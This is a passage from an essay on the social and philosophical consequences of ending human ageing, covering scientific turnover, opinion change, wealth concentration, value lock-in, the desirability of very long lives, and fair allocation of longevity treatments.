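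After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The gap widened over time, and after five years the other scientists had made up for the whole decline. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 percent rose by 38 percent, while the number of rarely cited ones did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the field before.

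Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' prominence made outsiders reluctant to challenge them, since the effect was larger when the star had been more eminent. The stars do not seem to have kept rivals out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge American medical research grants, and only three edited journals. The effect seemed weaker where the star's collaborators still had influence over grants and journals.

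This does not prove that science as a whole gains from these deaths. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The counts also leave out the star's own papers, which stop at death. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay points out that longer lives would save great minds, such as the mathematician John von Neumann, who died at 53, as well as dictators.

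The effect was also small and uncertain for scientists who died at an older age, perhaps because they had already begun to withdraw from their fields. If so, a treatment that kept 90-year-olds as energetic as 60-year-olds could make it harder for newcomers to enter.

Sandberg expects long lives to cause more trouble in universities than in dictatorships, and suggests that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. That limit looks far too long, because the star scientists in the study were typically only three or four decades past their degrees. Limits of 20 or 30 years on running a laboratory or department would do more, and scientists who reached them could move to another subject rather than retire.

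### How moral and political opinion changes

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones, which is called *cohort replacement*. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from about 12 percent in 1988 to 46 percent in 2010. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed roughly two-thirds of the change to people changing their minds and one-third to cohort replacement. Without cohort replacement, support would have reached only about 35 percent by 2010, and at that pace it would have taken about another decade to reach 46 percent.

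Ending ageing would probably have caused a smaller delay, because young people would still have reached voting age. But same-sex marriage is an unusually favourable case. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared the same Americans' answers over several years and found that, on most questions, adults' views varied around a settled position and rarely changed for good. Gay rights was one of the exceptions. Where adults seldom change their minds, longer lives would slow progress much more, though they would also slow changes for the worse.

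Older people do change their minds. Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler analysed American surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that people over 60 often changed their views more than people under 40, usually towards greater tolerance. Whole electorates can also change quickly. Swiss men rejected votes for women by 67 to 33 percent in 1959 but accepted them by 66 to 34 percent in 1971. Perhaps a quarter of the electorate had been replaced in those 12 years. Even if every man who left had been an opponent and every newcomer a supporter, turnover would explain only 25 points of the 33-point rise in support.

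Some supporters of life extension hope that people with biologically young brains would stay open to new ideas. A young brain would help if people become stubborn because their brains age, but it would do less to change someone who had built a career or a fortune on the old way of doing things. The evidence from science points to the second problem, since star scientists' reputations deterred newcomers whatever the condition of the stars' brains.

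Cotton-Barratt also asks whether it would have been good for people to stop ageing 100, 300 or 1,000 years ago, and leans towards no. An electorate that still included most adults from 1726 would contain many people who had grown up thinking slavery was normal. Some would have changed their minds, as many people did during the campaigns against it, but nobody knows how much a person's values can change over three centuries.

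### Fortunes that never pass to heirs

Death usually divides a fortune among several heirs, and in many countries the government takes a share. Without death, one owner could keep collecting returns indefinitely. The table shows what happens to $1 million over 200 years, after inflation, if nobody spends any of it. The last two columns also adjust for assumed wage growth of 2 percent a year. In the last column, each owner's money passes to two children every 30 years after a 40 percent tax, leaving 64 owners by the end.

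| Return per year | One owner | One owner, relative to wages | Each of 64 heirs, relative to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $52 million | $1 million | $730 |
| 3% | $369 million | $7 million | $5,100 |
| 5% | $17.3 billion | $329 million | $240,000 |

At a 5 percent return, the owner who never dies becomes 329 times richer relative to wage earners, while each heir ends up with about a quarter of the original fortune. The result depends heavily on the gap between returns and wage growth. An owner who spent 2 percent of the fortune each year would end up close to the result in the 3 percent row. If every rich person saved this much, their wealth would outgrow the economy and returns would probably fall.

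Few fortunes would grow without interruption for 200 years. If each owner had a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything through war, fraud or bad investments, only about one fortune in eight would survive that long. But the surviving fortunes could be enormous, and their owners could use them to influence governments.

Ordinary workers would benefit from compounding too. Someone who saved $5,000 a year at a 3 percent return would have about $377,000 after 40 years and $3 million after 100. Much of the new inequality would therefore be between old and young, and young people could no longer expect to inherit a house or savings from their parents.

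Advanced AI could make this gap harder to close. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if labour's share of income shrinks, most income will go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. A young person who owned neither would then have little chance of catching up through hard work, whether or not the owners still aged.

A wealth tax could replace taxes on inheritance. An annual tax of 1.7 percent has the same effect over 30 years as a 40 percent tax at death. To also reduce a fortune as much as dividing it between two children does, the annual rate would have to be about 3.9 percent. Governments have found even much lower rates hard to sustain, because wealthy people can move abroad and many assets are difficult to value. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had an annual wealth tax in 1990,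 but only four still did in 2017.

### Waiting for someone to leave

Senior jobs would also open up less often. A university with 30 professorships would have about one opening a year if each professor stayed for 30 years, but only one a decade if each stayed for 300.

Changes in retirement rules have already slowed generational turnover on a smaller scale. In 1994, American universities lost the right to force professors to retire at 70, and the economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Card found that retirement rates at 70 and 71 then fell by about two-thirds. When Italy suddenly raised its pension age in 2011, younger people received smaller pay rises and fewer promotions in firms where older colleagues had to stay on.

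Longer careers need not leave young people without work, because older workers spend their wages, which creates jobs for others, and the total number of jobs can grow with the population. But a company still needs only one chief executive. Younger people could start their own companies, but they would need capital, much of which would belong to the people they hoped to compete with. Fixed terms for senior posts would create more openings, and would be less harsh if pensions or retraining made it easy to begin another career at 120.

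### Lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use *lock-in* to mean that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. The essay *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* disputes his view that society is relatively easy to shape now and that history tends to move from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

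MacAskill is concerned mainly with AI. He argues, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that people can copy software almost perfectly, so an AI system could survive the loss of any particular machine. People in power could use such systems to preserve their own values indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They propose that an institution could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and use them to correct errors. They think it could pursue those goals for millions of years or longer if no outside force could disrupt it.

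A dictator needs soldiers and officials, whose loyalties may change and whose successors may have different beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a ruler could replace these people with robots and AI systems built to obey him, and use AI surveillance to find anyone who resisted. This would be a more reliable way to preserve a regime than any humans have had before.

If a ruler could use AI to entrench himself, a longer lifespan would add fairly little to the danger. His AI systems could carry out his wishes after he died, and most autocratic regimes already survive the death of their leader. AI would probably also have its effect sooner. If a treatment for ageing arrived in the 2030s, it would begin to extend the rule of a 60-year-old dictator only in about the 2050s, when he would otherwise have died, whereas an automated army could entrench him as soon as he had one.

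Advanced AI and life extension could still be more dangerous together. A dictator today is threatened first by rivals and later by old age, and he might use AI to suppress his rivals and medicine to delay aging. His followers might also obey him more willingly while he is alive than they would obey an AI system enforcing his instructions after his death. But a living ruler can lose interest, make a deal or change his mind, so his regime might be less rigid than one run by AI systems designed never to change their goals.

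A comment on *Against immortality* argues that life extension will probably come in small steps, perhaps a year of extra life at a time, which would let society observe the effects and adjust. That is a good reason not to settle every question about pensions, promotions or taxes in advance. The argument is weaker for autocracies, because a ruler who benefited from the early steps could prevent the adjustment.

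Long lives might also give people a reason to take better care of the distant future. Someone with a 0.07 percent yearly risk of death would have an 81 percent chance of being alive in 300 years, and would have to live with whatever climate and government existed then. But people also neglect the future out of impatience. A person who gave each year 3 percent less weight than the one before would value a benefit 300 years away at about one nine-thousandth of the same benefit today. The same self-interest could also do harm, since a ruler or landowner who expected to be alive in 300 years would have more reason to make his position permanent.

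## Whether a much longer life is good for the person who lives it

Even if a society adjusted well to very long lives, the people living them could grow tired of being alive. Philosophers who ask whether more life would be good for these people usually start with why death is bad for the person who dies.

### Death as a loss of good years

According to the *deprivation account*, death is bad for people because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. This implies that more good life is better at any age. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) compares the poet Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more, but Tolstoy may still have lost a great deal. Nagel does not think it matters that 82 is a normal age to die. If everyone were bound to spend their last six months in agony, he argues, the inevitability would not make the agony any less unpleasant.

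The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. Nagel replies with the case of an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. The man does not mind, yet most people would say that something terrible has happened to him. A person can therefore suffer a misfortune without feeling it, because his life is worse than the one he could have had.

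On this account, ending ageing would make each death a greater loss. A man who dies at 80 today loses about ten years of life, but if nobody aged he would lose an average of 1,400.

The account values extra years only if they are good ones. Nagel goes further, claiming that experience is so valuable in itself that life is worth living even when its bad parts outweigh its good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) answers that most people would rather be unconscious during surgery than feel it. The objection is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the five-hundredth year of a life would be worth having.

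### The Makropulos argument

In a play by Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos takes an elixir and stays 42 for three centuries. At 342 she is bored and emotionally cold, so she refuses another dose and dies. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her.

His argument relies on what he calls *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to stay alive. A woman who wants to die may still want food for as long as she lives, so her hunger gives her no reason to go on. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life does have a reason, because he can help her only if he survives. The argument can be set out in four steps:

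1. People have good reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. If their character stays the same, an endless life will eventually exhaust those desires and leave them bored.
3. If their character keeps changing enough to supply new desires, the later person either is not clearly them or leads a life with little connection to anything they want now.
4. So nobody has good reason to want an endless life.

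Williams thought that people can live too long, but also that it is a misfortune to die while they still have such desires.

In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher John Martin Fischer disputes the second step. He imagines studying physics, breaking off for a walk or dinner with a friend, and returning refreshed, and he sees no reason why this could not go on indefinitely. Elsewhere he separates pleasures that people exhaust, such as climbing a mountain once to prove they can, from repeatable ones such as food, music and sex. The supply of things to do also keeps growing, since novels are published faster than anyone can read them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives a similar example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe and might never finish.

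Fischer also rejects the first step. He argues that a bored passenger on a long flight, with only crosswords and bland meals to look forward to, would not want the plane to explode. Similarly, a life without projects can contain enough small pleasures to be better than death. This seems right, but it is a modest defence of immortality, and Fischer accepts that boredom can become so severe that a person enjoys nothing.

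Nagel once suggested imagining a weekly choice between another healthy week and a painless death. Fischer says he would always choose the week, and that this is equivalent to choosing to live forever. But accepting an irrevocable eternity would remove the option of choosing death later, and no one can know what they would choose after 50,000 years. Gorman thinks Williams's best argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a few people may be psychologically suited to immortality, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. That bet is much less risky if people can choose death when they have had enough.

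The argument is weak when applied to a life of 150 years. Many healthy 80-year-olds still have plans they care about, and their characters need not change more in the next 70 years than they did in the last 70.

The second step still looks doubtful over 1,000 years, because new interests would keep appearing. Someone born in 1026 could have taken up printing in the fifteenth century and photography in the nineteenth. But she could hardly have cared about both without changing a great deal, so the argument depends on the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that many people would welcome a gradual change in their interests, and would certainly prefer it to annihilation. Expecting to have different tastes at 60 does not make a 20-year-old refuse to live that long.

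Williams's argument is strongest against an unlimited life. A brain of finite size can store only so many memories, so over endless time it would have to repeat itself or forget. Forgetting would relieve the boredom, but the person would lose her links to her own past. No treatment for ageing would make life unlimited, though, because people would still die in accidents. At a 0.07 percent yearly risk of death, fewer than one person in 1,000 would live another 10,000 years.

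### How much a person of 40 should care about being 800

A 40-year-old may care little about being alive at 800, even if they would thoroughly enjoy life at that age. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) describes the usual view of self-interest, on which people should give equal weight to every part of their future. Parfit challenged that view. He argued that psychological connections, such as shared memories, intentions and traits of character, give people special reason to care about their future selves. These connections weaken with time, so it can be rational to care less about the distant future.

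McMahan, in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, turns this idea into a rule. The strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is related to the future self who would receive it. This relation includes direct psychological connections, such as memories, and *psychological continuity*, which consists of overlapping chains of those connections. A woman of 800 who remembered nothing from before 700 might still be continuous with herself at 40, because she remembers being 750, at 750 she remembered being 700, and so on back to 40.

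Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, show how much depends on the strength of each link. Suppose that a person keeps a share w of her psychology from one year to the next, and that the strength of a chain is the product of its links. If each year of life has wellbeing u, the next x years are worth

u·w·(1 − w^x)/(1 − w)

to her now. As x grows, this approaches u·w/(1 − w), so even an endless future has a limited value. The table applies the formula to a 40-year-old who is certain to reach the age shown. The values are in years of undiminished concern.

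| Share kept each year | Lives to 80 | Lives to 150 | Lives to 1,000 | Never dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 110 | 960 | no limit |
| 99.9% | 39 | 104 | 617 | 999 |
| 99% | 33 | 66 | 99 | 99 |
| 95% | 17 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

If each future year matters to a 40-year-old in proportion to how much of her present psychology remains, and she keeps 99 percent of it from one year to the next, living to 150 instead of 80 about doubles the value of her future. Living forever adds only about 50 percent to the value of living to 150. Nobody has measured the true share, and a single number may not capture it, because some traits last a lifetime while most memories of an ordinary day disappear within weeks.

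The size of the share also affects how much a small chance of a very long life should matter to people. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume a yearly risk of death of 0.13 percent, the American figure at age 30, which would give someone who doesn't age an average of about 770 more years. If a 30-year-old has more than an 8 percent chance of successful treatment, most of her expected years lie more than a century ahead. But if her psychological links fade by 1 percent a year, about two-thirds of the value of her future falls within the next century, even if the treatment is certain to work.

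Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, concludes that a lifespan much longer than today's would be undesirable. According to the summary in Harris (2002), *A Response to Walter Glannon*, he argues that extending a person's biological life would not extend her psychological life to match, and that beyond some point she might no longer be the same person. But weak psychological links between a person at 40 and at 800 do not alone make the longer life undesirable. They give her little reason at 40 to value being 800, but she should not want to avoid a future just because she values it only slightly.

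The same woman would also have as strong an interest at 799 in reaching 800 as a 40-year-old has in reaching 41. Harris has similarly argued that a person at each stage of a long life can look forward to the next, even if by the last stage they have forgotten the first. The fading links between distant stages are therefore no reason for her to die at any point between 40 and 800, though they are a reason not to sacrifice much at 40 for the sake of her life at 800.

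People may also have more reason to fear a bad distant future than to look forward to a good one. McMahan imagines someone who knows that a procedure will erase all her memories, beliefs and desires, and that she will be tortured immediately afterward. She would still have reason to fear the torture. He thinks the mere continuity of her consciousness is enough to justify that fear, but gives her much less reason to care about distant benefits.

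Unlike Parfit, McMahan requires the links to run through the same working brain, so on his view a perfect replica of a person would not give her what she wants from survival. This could matter in practice if very long lives require doctors to replace lost neurons, as Efimov and colleagues suggest based on their model. McMahan's condition would rule out replacing a whole brain at once but would probably allow replacing a few neurons at a time, since he is concerned with the continuity of the brain's structure and function as well as its matter.

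### The case for a natural limit

Leon Kass, an American physician and ethicist, argues in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things, that mortality is a blessing for the individual. He doubts that 20 extra years would bring a proportionate increase in pleasure, and asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games. He also thinks that a limited lifespan makes people take life seriously, deepens love and the appreciation of beauty, and lets people act nobly by risking their lives for something greater.

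Kass concedes that the desire to understand things and the best friendships, two of the activities Fischer relies on, may not need a time limit. Many other deadlines would remain even if people stopped ageing. A child would still be six for only a year, and a rival could still publish first. People who expected to live for centuries could still die tomorrow, and would risk losing many more years than we do by running into a burning building. By Kass's reasoning, that would make the act nobler, although fewer people might do it.

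His more persuasive argument is about the mind. Even healthy and successful people, he says, often lose their ambition and their capacity for surprise or indignation as they gain experience, while children see the world afresh. Keeping the brain young might not prevent this. But the description fits some people much better than others, and someone who had lost her ambition at 90 might recover it in a new career if she had another century to live.

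Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, thought that people could achieve most of life's possibilities by their late seventies or early eighties, and that death after that would be sad but acceptable. In *Setting Limits* (1987) he proposed an age limit on expensive life-extending care, and in Commonweal's *Turning 70* he said such a limit would need democratic consent. He later claimed, according to a 2004 report in Reason, that doubling human lifespans would be a net loss for individuals as well as society. Cato Unbound's *Making Death Optional* (2007) quotes him as saying, "Nature knew what it was doing" when it arranged for people to age and die. That is a poor reason to accept ageing, because natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, whether or not they are good for the individual.

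Callahan (2003), in *Is Research a Moral Obligation?*, argues that relieving disease is good, but that nobody has a right to demand that others research a cure, and that money spent on medicine could go to schools or jobs. This is a fair argument about priorities, but it does not show that people would be worse off if the research succeeded.

Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) suggests why such arguments appeal to people. A dragon demands thousands of human lives every day. Since nobody can kill it, people build railways to deliver the victims and teach that being eaten gives life meaning. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects in a speech much like Kass's essay. The missile works, and the king regrets that his people did not start building it years earlier. Bostrom argues that accepting death was sensible when nobody could prevent it, but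 becomes dangerous if it discourages people from trying.

The fable does not refute Kass, because a belief can be true even if people adopted it for comfort. The fable also assumes that dying after a full life resembles being eaten, which Kass disputes. But it gives good reason to test his arguments by reversing them, as Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If living 20 years longer would make life less serious, living 20 years less should make it more serious, yet hardly anyone would welcome a shorter life. Kass would have to explain why the lifespan we happen to have is close to the best one.

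### Purpose when machines do the work

AI could weaken one of the best replies to Williams, which is that projects such as curing diseases and understanding physics could last for centuries. An AI capable of ending ageing might complete much of that work within decades.

Bostrom examines this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. People would lose paid work, and machines might also be better at raising children or choosing a person's hobbies, so almost any effort would seem pointless. He thinks people could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty and take part in traditions that require a human being. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they use a club to move a ball they could carry to the hole.

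If machines did all the work, people could still play games, which satisfy many retired people, and friends who want their company would not want a machine instead. But someone who values her work because patients would die without her would lose something that games cannot replace. Brain technology might stop her feeling bored, as Bostrom notes, without making her life more interesting. A longer life would prolong this loss, but a short life in the same world would involve it too, so it is a stronger objection to complete automation than to long life.

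### How long people say they want to live

Surveys suggest that most people's desire for life has a limit, at least when they are not promised good health, though Kass believes it has none. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38 percent said yes and 56 percent said no, although about two-thirds thought that most other people would accept. The median ideal lifespan was 90, roughly 11 years above American life expectancy at the time.

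Guaranteed health seems to make a large difference to how long people want to live. Donner and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 Americans whether they would choose to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. With physical and mental health guaranteed, 797 chose 120 or more, and the most popular answer was an unlimited life. The options probably encouraged high answers, since anyone who wanted more than 85 years had to choose at least 120.

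Enthusiasm was lower in a 2021 American survey by Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey, which asked about a treatment that would stop ageing and let people live indefinitely. About a third of young adults said they would use it, and somewhat more said they would not. Older respondents were no keener.

Together, the surveys suggest that many people who reject a longer life are picturing a longer old age. The surveys are weak evidence of what people would do if the treatment existed. A 30-year-old who is content with 90 years may feel differently at 89, especially if she is healthy and her friends are taking the treatment.

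### Refusing treatment and stopping it

In many countries, competent adults can refuse medical treatment even if they will die without it. The same right would allow people to decline a drug against ageing, which would answer much of Williams's worry about tedium. If the drug required regular doses, a woman with the body of a 30-year-old could stop taking it and age normally, and she would have perhaps 50 years to change her mind. After a permanent gene therapy, someone who had tired of life could not go back to ageing normally and would have to wait for an accident or seek assisted dying, which is illegal in most countries.

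*Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (First Things, 2009) argues that if death were no longer inevitable, people would have to choose to die, and few could bring themselves to do it. It cites Kass's view that gradual frailty "weans us from attachment to life". Someone who stopped taking a life-extending drug would still experience that decline, so this objection applies mainly to permanent treatments. But she would know that she could start taking the drug again, and her family might beg her to.

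Heirs waiting for a person's money or younger colleagues waiting for her job might press her to stop treatment. Pension rules could also make the right to refuse treatment less valuable. If governments raised the retirement age to 108 because most people lived to 150, someone who declined treatment would probably die before collecting a pension. Governments would have to let people who aged normally retire earlier to protect that choice.

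## Fairness when not everyone can have the treatment

If a longer life is good for the person who lives it, people who cannot have one miss out on something important. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth already differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. A treatment for ageing would probably go first to people who could pay for it, most of whom already live longer than other people. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?*, Singer (2012) fears a world where most people are poor and die at an age when the rich still have nine-tenths of their lives ahead of them.

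In 2007 the Dutch ethicists Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget called injustice the most compelling objection to research on extending life. They asked how anyone could justify extending the lives of people who already had more. Inequality in length of life is also deeper than most other kinds, because people have to be alive to enjoy anything else or to catch up. Those who accept this argument conclude that societies should withhold the treatment, or at least delay it until everyone can have it.

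Pijnenburg and Leget thought that people had a right to go on living up to the average lifespan, but that living beyond it was a kind of enhancement. The average is a poor place to draw that line because it changes. Han and de Magalhães (2026) report in *The ethics case for longevity science* that it has more than doubled worldwide in 150 years. Much of the care that people now expect at 70 would therefore once have counted as enhancement.

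### Levelling down

Withholding the treatment would shorten some lives without lengthening any others. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means making people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, compares it with refusing to treat one twin's curable cancer because the other twin's cancer is incurable. European hospitals perform kidney transplants that many poor countries cannot offer, and nobody proposes stopping these transplants until every patient in the world can have one.

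Davis calls such a ban "equality by denial" in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018). He agrees that it would be unjust for the rich to live centuries longer than everyone else, but doesn't think a ban is the remedy. Harris adds that governments could hardly ban longer life on its own, because a drug that slowed ageing would also prevent disease. To enforce a ban, officials would have to let people die at 50 because the only cure might keep them alive to 200.

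This does not excuse rich countries from sharing. Harris thinks justice requires "strenuous and realistic efforts" to provide the treatment fairly, and suggests that Europeans should perhaps feel guilty that poor countries go without transplants. Han and de Magalhães also want governments to correct unequal access through subsidies and regulation, without stopping research. De Magalhães has a stake in the outcome because he is chief scientific officer of YouthBio Therapeutics. The principle is sound, but it helps poor patients only if someone acts on it. Many people who needed HIV drugs died before they could get them.

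A delay would also lead to the deaths of some people who could have had the treatment. It might not even help the poor get the treatment sooner, since early buyers help to pay for factories. Governments could instead approve the drug on condition that its owner licensed it to generic manufacturers.

### When treating some people harms the rest

People without the treatment may lose something when others get it, contrary to what the objection to levelling down assumes. Research on ageing, for example, uses money that could save lives now. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes prevent a death for roughly $5,000. At that price, the $144 million that ARPA-H committed to ageing research in 2026 could prevent about 29,000 deaths, mostly of young children.

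But cancelling the research would help those children only if the money went to malaria instead. Singer expects rich countries to keep spending most of their research money on their own citizens' diseases, so he thinks research on ageing is a better bet than many fields that get more funding, because even a small chance of success could bring enormous benefits. His argument is convincing if the money would otherwise go to another American cancer project, but much weaker if a foundation or a poor country's health ministry would otherwise spend it on vaccines.

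Davis also worries that the rich would use their extra time to consolidate their advantages. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, describes a subtler danger to democracy, which depends on citizens taking each other's interests seriously. That is easier when their lives follow a similar course. Rich and poor people now have similar ideas of what it means to turn 30 or 50. If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean something different to each group, and the rich might come to see the poor as another kind of creature.

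Blake cites evidence that wealthy people already tend to blame poverty on the failings, or even the biology, of the poor. That evidence concerns money rather than lifespan, so his prediction is only a plausible guess, and he does not consider it a decisive reason to reject life extension. If he is right, withholding the treatment would protect the political standing of the poor and so would not be mere levelling down. Taxes and term limits could protect that standing without loss of life, unless the long-lived already controlled the government.

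Seeing others live much longer might also make a short life feel worse. In *Collective suttee* (2004), Davis weighs this burden against the years that treated people would gain. The title refers to the killing of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, which he compares to stopping some people from outliving everyone else. He concludes that the burden is probably too small to justify denying others decades or centuries of life.

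A rough calculation shows how this depends on the number of people who get the treatment. Suppose that a share s of people get it and gain g years each. The others have 40 years left, and distress lowers the quality of those years by a share d. Total distress outweighs the total gain if

(1 − s) × 40 × d > s × g

The table shows how large d would have to be.

| Share of people who get the treatment | Each gains 20 years | Each gains 70 years | Each gains 1,360 years |
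|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 10% | 5.6% | 19% | impossible |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

Davis's conclusion holds if half of all people get the treatment. If only 1 percent do, and each gains 70 years, the distress would need to lower everyone else's quality of life by only 1.8 percent, the equivalent of losing about eight months of life, to outweigh the benefit. So if we add up the burdens, a ban could be justified when very few people would benefit.

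Comparing individuals gives a different answer, because a ban would take 70 years of life from each person who would otherwise be treated, and spare each of the others a harm equivalent to losing eight months. This comparison seems more convincing, since few people would let someone die 70 years early to spare 99 others some envy. A ban might not even spare them much, because they would still know that a treatment existed and that they could never have it.

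Some of the burdens on people without the treatment would go beyond hurt feelings. For example, an employer might prefer to train someone with a century of work ahead of her. But laws against discrimination could deal with that while doing far less harm than a ban on the treatment.

### Who should go first

Even a government that wanted to treat everyone might have too few doses at first. For example, it might have one dose for three patients. Without the dose, a 30-year-old woman in a poor country can expect to live 40 more years, a healthy 50-year-old man in a rich country 35, and a dying 85-year-old woman one.

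The best choice depends partly on the drug. A drug that slows aging might double the years each patient has left, while one that reverses aging might give each patient 100 more years. The table shows who would get the dose under different rules.

| Rule | Slowing drug | Rejuvenating drug |
|---|---|---|
| Most life-years gained | the 30-year-old, who gains 40 (the others gain 35 and 1) | the 85-year-old, who gains 99 (the others gain 65 and 60) |
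| Lottery | each has a one-in-three chance | each has a one-in-three chance |
| Worst-off first, judged by whole life | the 30-year-old | the 30-year-old |
| Worst-off first, judged by years left | the 85-year-old | the 85-year-old |
| Fair innings | the 30-year-old | the 30-year-old |

The healthy 50-year-old does not come first under any of these rules, although he would probably be first in an open market.

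If the aim is to gain the most life-years, the 85-year-old's claim to the rejuvenating drug is even stronger when the shortage will end in ten years. She will be dead by then, while the 50-year-old, based on the American figures, has only about a 6 percent chance of dying in that time. But counting life-years can penalise people for being poor. Someone who stopped ageing could expect 1,400 more years in a safe country, but only about 330 where violence, accidents and infections raised the yearly risk of death to 0.3 percent. Officials who wanted the most life-years would therefore send the drug to the safest countries first.

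A lottery spares officials from judging whose life is worth more. According to Harris in *Value of Life*, many people would want to consider a patient's dependants, usefulness to the community or moral character. Officials running a lottery would not have to weigh these. But a lottery for the slowing drug would produce about 25 extra years on average, compared with 40 if the 30-year-old got the dose. Lotteries make more sense among people with similar needs, such as a thousand healthy 50-year-olds.

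Treating the worst-off first can be very wasteful if officials consider only who is closest to death. They would give a drug that slows ageing to an 85-year-old who would gain one year instead of a 30-year-old who would gain 40. *Prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, also takes the size of the benefit into account. It would favour the 85-year-old only if their one year mattered more than 40 times as much as each of the 30-year-old's. Lewis thinks, in *How much life does a man need?*, that we should judge how well off people are over their whole lives. Otherwise, he says, a frail 120-year-old could have a stronger claim to life-saving care than a 10-year-old who had always been healthy.

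The *fair innings* rule gives priority to people who have not yet had a normal lifespan. Harris originally put that at about 70 years, but *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* suggests that 80 might be a better figure now. The 30-year-old would come first, then the 50-year-old, then the 85-year-old. On a stricter version, only years before 80 count. The 30-year-old expects to die at 70, so she has a claim to ten more years, but the 50-year-old, who expects to reach 85, has none. Vaccines, clean water and ordinary hospitals might provide those ten years more cheaply than a longevity drug.

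Jecker, Schiff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole world in *Leaving no one behind*. They compare equal shares, priority for the worst-off and a guaranteed minimum, and argue that the first aim should be to bring everyone up to a minimum healthspan. They also think research on ageing should be a priority.

Slower ageing could undermine the fair innings rule. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) argues that if medicine can keep extending life, the rule can no longer justify refusing care to people who have passed the normal span. But the rule could define a fair innings as the lifespan most people get, rather than by a biological limit. That lifespan would still be about 80 if only 1 percent had the treatment, and would rise as more people got it. The rule could also mean that everyone should have an equal lifespan. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings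 or a Complete Life*, considers this somewhat implausible, because it would then be unfair for anyone to outlive anyone else. It would also encourage levelling down.

### How age affects a person's claim

Bostrom considers four ways age might make one person worse off than another. He uses them to ask how quickly people should want advanced AI, but they apply just as well to a queue for treatment. The table shows the results for the same three patients. The last measure, which he calls the "full cup", assumes that years beyond about 70 add little to a life.

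| Measure | 30-year-old | 50-year-old | 85-year-old | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left | 40 | 35 | 1 | the 85-year-old |
| Years already had | 30 | 50 | 85 | the 30-year-old |
| Expected total years | 70 | 85 | 86 | the 30-year-old |
| Full cup: years still short of 70 | 40 | 20 | 0 | the 30-year-old |

Bostrom uses an example to argue against counting the years people have already had. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Having had fewer years seems a poor reason to choose the 10-year-old. Bostrom thinks their claims are probably equal, since each would live to 30 without the dose and 50 with it. If either claim is stronger, he thinks it is the 20-year-old's, because the 20-year-old has less time left.

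A defender of fair innings could agree that the two claims are equal, since both patients would fall equally far short of a normal lifespan. But if a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would both die next week, and one dose could give either of them 20 more years, most people would probably choose the 20-year-old. Fair innings supports that choice because it counts total years of life, while counting only the years left gives neither patient priority.

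Bostrom also rejects the idea that a life fills up like a cup. He suspects that people undervalue life after 70 because they associate it with illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He sees no reason why extra years would stop being valuable if medicine restored people's youth.

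That is a good argument against the full cup but not against the fair innings rule, and Bostrom distinguishes the two. An 80-year-old may value another year as much as a 20-year-old does and still have a weaker claim to the only dose, because he has already had 60 more years of life.

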